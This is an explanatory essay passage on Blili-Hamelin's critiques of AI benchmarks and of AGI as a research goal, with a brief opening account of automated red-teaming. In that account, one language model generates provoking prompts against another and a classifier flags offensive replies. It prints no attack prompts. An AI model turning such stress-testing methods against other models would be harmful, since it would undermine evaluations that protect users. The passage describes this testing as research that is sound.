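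Automated testing avoids the wages and boredom of human testing. In 2022 Google DeepMind had one language model write prompts to provoke another, while a third program, a classifier, flagged offensive replies. The researchers tested roughly ten times as many prompts as Anthropic's crowdworkers did. They also found that one offensive joke appeared hundreds of times in the model's training data, so they had a specific item to remove. Automated attacks may be less inventive than human ones, and a biased classifier will misjudge some replies, so people still have to check the results. Singh and colleagues see automation as a complement to human testers. AVID has since come to depend on automation for most of its reports.

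Part of this quarrel is only about the term "red-teaming". Some security professionals object that testing for fairness "is not really red-teaming". They are right if the term means a trained team that imitates an attacker after an organisation has done its other checks, and by that definition DEF CON was not red-teaming either. Blili-Hamelin and his colleagues could give up the name without losing anything important. Salvaggio's rule is also closer to the security tradition than it looks, since military red teams exist to bring in people who don't share the organisation's assumptions.

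The main disagreement is over who may decide that a model has failed. Experts and automated tools are clearly the better choice for leaked data, break-ins and help with weapons, because almost everyone agrees on what failure looks like. For insults, stereotypes and ignorance about particular places, the people affected know things that the experts don't. But a few volunteers at a hacker conference aren't a representative sample, and one offended tester can't show how common a problem is. Someone with statistical training still has to measure the problems that the public says are worth measuring.

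## What does he argue about benchmarks, intelligence and AGI?

Someone who measures a problem must first decide what counts as doing well. In three papers from 2023 to 2025, Blili-Hamelin argues that this decision is never purely technical, first for benchmarks and then for AGI. Leif Hancox-Li, who was at the bank Capital One when the first paper came out, co-wrote all three.

### From IQ tests to AI benchmarks

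Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023), in *Making Intelligence*, start from what philosophers call a thick concept, one that describes and evaluates at once. If you call a colleague open-minded, you describe how she reacts to new evidence and you also praise her for it. "Health" is another example. The argument then runs roughly like this:

1. Intelligence, in the sense in which people can have more or less of it, is a thick concept. To decide which abilities belong to it is partly to decide which abilities are worth having.
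2. Nobody can test every ability, so a test designer must include some tasks and leave out others. The facts alone don't settle which.
3. AI benchmarks are built like IQ tests. Both set standard tasks, score performance and rank the results as better or worse.
4. Ethical and political values therefore enter AI benchmarks where they enter IQ tests, and researchers should state them openly.

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li defend the second step against a statistical objection. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a hidden factor, *g*, to explain this. If intelligence is *g*, the objection goes, nobody has to judge which abilities matter. They reply that *g* covers only general performance. Researchers can't use it to decide how to divide up narrower abilities such as working memory, or to explain why any of them deserves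 a test.

They find values in three places. One is the choice of tasks. The first IQ test, from 1905, was meant to pick out schoolchildren with learning difficulties, and that purpose influenced what it tested. In AI, the language benchmark SuperGLUE averages a model's scores on eight tasks into a single number. An invented example with two tasks shows how much can depend on the averaging:

| Model | Translation | Spotting abuse | Average, equal weights | Average, translation weighted three to one |
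|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 75 | 82.5 |
| B | 80 | 76 | 78 | 79 |

Model B wins with equal weights, and Model A wins with the other weights. Equal weights aren't neutral either, because they imply that spotting abuse matters as much as translation.

The second place is validity, meaning whether a test measures anything real or useful. Defenders of IQ tests point out that scores predict school results, jobs and health, which are outcomes researchers check because people care about them. AI researchers often test a model on examples held back from the dataset used to train it. A good score then shows little about how the model will do in other settings, and someone has to decide which settings matter.

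The third is path dependence, where an early choice makes alternatives harder to adopt later. If a school gives extra teaching to pupils with high IQ scores, they will probably do better later, and the test will seem to have predicted their success. Something similar may have happened with GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor. Seven of its eight tasks involve matching sequences, which suits transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots. Researchers may have neglected other designs because they did badly on GLUE, and nobody knows how well those designs would perform with the same money and attention.

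Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li still keep a limited form of value-neutrality. Once researchers have settled the tasks and the standard of validity, only considerations about truth, such as accuracy and consistency, should determine the results. A researcher may refuse on ethical grounds to build a benchmark for sorting faces by gender, but she should not lower a model's score because she dislikes the company that made it.

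This makes the view more plausible and less radical than it first sounds. Scientists in every field choose their questions partly by what people care about. Epidemiologists study malaria because it kills people, but the number of parasites in a blood sample is still a plain fact. A defender of benchmarks could say that scores are facts in the same way. That seems right for a narrow test, such as whether a program multiplies correctly. It is much less convincing when an average score on eight tasks is presented as a measure of general language understanding, because the choice of tasks determines what the score means.

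The authors recommend that benchmark designers document their values and that ethics reviewers look for those values in papers. They present HELM as an example to follow. It is a benchmark that reports several measures for each use of a language model and states what it leaves out. They admit that little is known about whether ethics review changes what researchers do.

### What people mean by AGI

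The second paper, *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), came about because Talia Ringer's group had set out to criticise AGI and found that people meant too many different things by the term. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Andrew Smart, a researcher at Google, therefore sorted the definitions by the choices their writers had made.

Two examples of this sorting are the economic definition in OpenAI's charter and "Levels of AGI", a 2023 Google DeepMind proposal for grading progress. The paper discusses the charter mainly under economic value, so the charter's other entries here are inferences from its wording.

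| Choice | OpenAI's charter | "Levels of AGI" |
|---|---|---|
| Is economic value the measure? | Yes | Not by itself |
| Must the system act in the physical world? | Not stated, though much paid work is physical | No |
| Must it work as a human mind does, or only match the results? | Results | Results |
| How general must it be? | Most economically valuable work | A wide range of tasks |
| Must the definition be measurable? | Not stated | Yes |

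Each of these answers is a value judgment, not a discovery about intelligence. For example, leaving physical tasks out of a definition implies that mental work matters more, and it may reduce funding for robots that could help in a care home.

The taxonomy also distinguishes people who treat intelligence as a property of one system from those, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who also compare machines with whole firms or with humanity. People also disagree about which benchmarks measure progress. Some researchers look for a *g* factor in AI systems and so face the same disputes as those who study *g* in humans.

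The most interesting entry concerns goals. Many AI researchers define intelligence as skill at achieving whatever goals an agent has, a view the authors call the "instrumentality thesis". A machine could be brilliant by this definition even if its only goal were to make paperclips. The authors point out that intelligence could instead include the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing, and they ask whether people want machines that obey or machines that can dissent. Many people who worry about AI safety would choose obedience, at least for now. That choice would lend the paper some support, because they would make it for ethical and practical reasons, not because of what the word "intelligence" means.

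The criticism of "Levels of AGI" is subtler. The paper aims to provide a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. But the best language for assessing risks may not be the best for measuring progress, and assessing risks requires deciding which ones matter most. The paper also rejects a rival definition, under which an AI counts as AGI if it can turn $100,000 into $1 million, partly because that definition might create risks of its own, which is a sensible reason but still a value judgment.

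Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the people AI will affect to have a say in what developers build. They suggest elected representatives and citizens' assemblies among the alternatives to a referendum on every question. Like *Experimental Publics*, the paper draws on John Dewey's view of democracy. It is much vaguer about what an assembly would do with a definition of AGI, and it leaves open whether to reform the idea of AGI or drop it.

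### Six traps

Ringer's project reached print in 2025. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that AGI shouldn't be the one aim that guides the whole field. The sixteen authors, who include researchers at Google, Hugging Face and several universities, published it at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They deliberately give no definition of AGI. Instead they describe six "traps" that make it harder to choose good goals:

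1. Illusion of consensus: people use the same word and assume they want the same thing.
2. Supercharging bad science: a vague goal produces claims that nobody can refute. Researchers who were only exploring what a model can do may later present the result as a test it passed.
3. Presuming value-neutrality: people treat a political or ethical choice as a technical one.
4. Goal lottery: luck and incentives select the goal, whatever its merits. One example is the race for top benchmark scores, which bring money and reputation.
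5. Generality debt: developers call a tool "general" and put off deciding what it is for. The authors count eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning.
6. Normalized exclusion: affected communities, other disciplines and anyone without enormous computing power have little influence over the goals. The authors cite a reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that tied AGI to $100 billion in profits.

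They recommend that researchers be specific about their goals, that the field pursue many goals in many ways, and that more kinds of people help choose those goals. The second recommendation would demand the most, since it could mean spreading computing power more evenly across different kinds of research.

None of the traps is unique to AGI. Blili-Hamelin told Hendrix in the podcast that every problem in the section on bad science exists without it. The paper claims that AGI makes them worse, which is plausible, but its evidence is mostly examples. The authors don't compare research that aims at AGI with similar research that doesn't, so it is hard to know how much of the harm would go away if people dropped the term.

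### Would a better definition be enough?

The paper ends with the objection that Blili-Hamelin and his coauthors take most seriously, which is that if AGI is vague, it could simply be defined properly. They grant that "Levels of AGI" avoids some of the traps, but give three reasons for rejecting this solution.

Their first reason is that people usually want AGI as a goal because it would unite the field, which conflicts with specificity and pluralism. A shared goal does conflict with pluralism, but it can still be specific. "Pass these 500 tests at the level of a competent adult" might be a foolish goal, but it isn't vague. The argument also applies only to a goal for the whole field, because a company can pursue AGI without asking everyone else to.

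Blili-Hamelin and his co-authors also seem unsure how far to go. Their plain-language summary of *Position* for the conference says that if specificity and pluralism are the answer, the field should avoid unifying goals "altogether". A footnote in the paper is more defensible. It says that they don't reject such goals in principle, and gives the climate crisis as a case where strong agreement may be crucial.

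Their second reason is hype. However carefully researchers define AGI, companies and politicians can exploit the expectations raised by the words "intelligence" and "general". This is probably true, but it is a stronger objection to the term than to the goal. A laboratory could call the same target "Level 4 performance" and avoid most of the hype. The authors could reply that any machine as capable as a person would attract hype under any name. They would then need to show that the hype does more harm than the goal does good, which they don't try to do.

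The third reason is that a unifying goal, if the field needs one, should be to support and benefit human beings. This is hard to disagree with, but people disagree about what benefits human beings at least as much as they disagree about AGI, so the goal could create its own illusion of consensus. It also isn't really a rival to AGI, since OpenAI's charter already gives its mission as making sure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Blili-Hamelin and his co-authors have a partial defence, because there are established ways to check whether a product helps the patients or students who use it, and they want democratic procedures to settle the rest.

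So the rebuttal doesn't show that a well-defined AGI goal would fail. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues nearly concede this when they write that they can't rule out versions of AGI that avoid the traps. But they have a good case against making AGI the field's default goal. Someone who wants the whole field to follow one goal should say what it is, whom it would serve and what the field would give up for it. Most discussion of AGI includes none of this.

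### His own view and his co-authors'

The title makes Blili-Hamelin seem more hostile to AGI than he is. He told Hendrix he was surprised by how many accounts of AGI he found "incredibly thoughtful", and he apparently saw himself as one of the milder members of the group. He worries that the term "AGI" hides disagreements about what matters and to whom, and he wants people to have those disagreements openly.

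Margaret Mitchell, a co-author at Hugging Face, described AGI as a narrative that helps people in power advance the technology they already want. Eryk Salvaggio, the artist whose rule for choosing red-teamers Blili-Hamelin admires, went further and said that AGI is a way of organising society and "literally not a technology at the moment". Salvaggio (2025) gives his own reading of the six traps in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* and states that his co-authors may not share it. He calls AGI "an imagined social arrangement", in which a superhuman decision-maker often replaces democratic politics.

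Hanna and Bender, who weren't among the sixteen, are harsher still. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), they say they think the term "AGI" helps technology executives avoid accountability while collecting private and public money. On that view, there isn't much point in reading the thoughtful accounts of AGI, whereas Blili-Hamelin thinks you can learn something about people's values from them.

The three guests also gave policymakers different advice. Salvaggio would ask anyone selling AGI what political idea it represents. Mitchell would ask what the technology should be useful for and what its makers must demonstrate to prove it. Blili-Hamelin told them to stop looking for "shiny stories" and to ask when consensus matters and how to reach it. Mitchell's advice is the easiest to use because an official could put her questions into a procurement form, while Blili-Hamelin's questions are about how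 a government should make decisions.

### Other answers, and the case for AGI

Direct replies to the paper are hard to find, but several later works address the same problem. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues take the approach that the earlier paper rejects. They define AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and test for it with tasks based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), they found a "jagged" profile, strong on tasks that depend on knowledge and very weak in areas such as long-term memory storage.

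That answers the complaint about vagueness well. It does less to address the concern about values, because the theory comes from the same tradition of mental testing that *Making Intelligence* criticises. It also doesn't explain why the standard should be a well-educated adult rather than, say, a good nurse.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, also want to replace AGI as the field's guiding goal. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, is a co-author. They argue that humans aren't truly general either, and point out that even Magnus Carlsen is bad at chess compared with a computer. They propose a single new goal, AI that can learn to exceed humans "at anything important that we can do", whereas Blili-Hamelin wants many goals. People disagree about what is important, so this proposal raises the old question again.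 *Pathways to AGI* (2026) is closer to Blili-Hamelin's position. It treats companies' definitions as political instruments and AGI as a contested area of research, not a milestone that one company can announce.

The best argument for AGI as a goal is that aiming for generality has worked. Developers trained language models to predict the next word and got systems that could do many things nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who thinks language is special because a system that masters it can take on an open-ended range of tasks. If so, a field that had divided its resources among many narrow goals might have missed the most productive one. The computer scientist Rich Sutton argued in 2019 that general methods that scale with computing power tend to beat methods modelled on human thought.

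AGI also gave ambitious researchers like Ben Goertzel a shared cause. Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term, told Musser that in the 1990s people took you for "a nutcase" if you talked about building thinking machines. Salvaggio replies that the world already has plenty of ambitious problems to work on.

Blili-Hamelin and his co-authors have a better answer in the history of deep learning. Researchers neglected deep learning for decades while the industry invested heavily in expert systems, programs that follow rules written by specialists. A field that puts everything into one approach can miss a better one for a long time. But this is an argument for pursuing several approaches, and AGI could reasonably be one of them, even one that gets a large share of the effort.

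### After GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, also said that AGI had arrived. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither man defined AGI or gave a test for it. Eighteen months earlier, Mitchell had predicted in the podcast that companies would announce AGI because they had spent so much money on it.

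Experts who agreed about what the new models could do still disagreed about whether to call them AGI. Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI arrived years ago, with the first large language models. Goertzel, who uses Astra, told Musser that it lacks a creative spark. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* had argued in June that more evidence of capability wouldn't settle what the term means, and so far the new models haven't settled it.

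Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 also fit the argument about benchmarks. In this test, a system explores unfamiliar environments and has to work out the goal for itself. AGI Society reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Both figures are correct, but the standard set-up is better for comparing companies' models on equal terms, while the other is better for finding out what Astra can do at its best.

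The rapid gains weaken some arguments that critics of AGI made in 2025. Salvaggio cited a survey of 475 AI researchers in which 76% thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI, and he called AGI a thought exercise rather than a practical research agenda. Neither point is very convincing now. The claim that pursuing generality makes for poor engineering is also harder to believe when the most general systems are among the most useful.

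Blili-Hamelin's main argument is about who chooses the AI field's goals and why. It doesn't depend on AI failing, because a lab can reach a badly chosen goal. If anything, the choice matters more when the lab succeeds. If a company aims to outperform people at most paid work and succeeds, a great many people who had no say in that goal will have to live with the result, whereas failure would mainly waste its investors' money.
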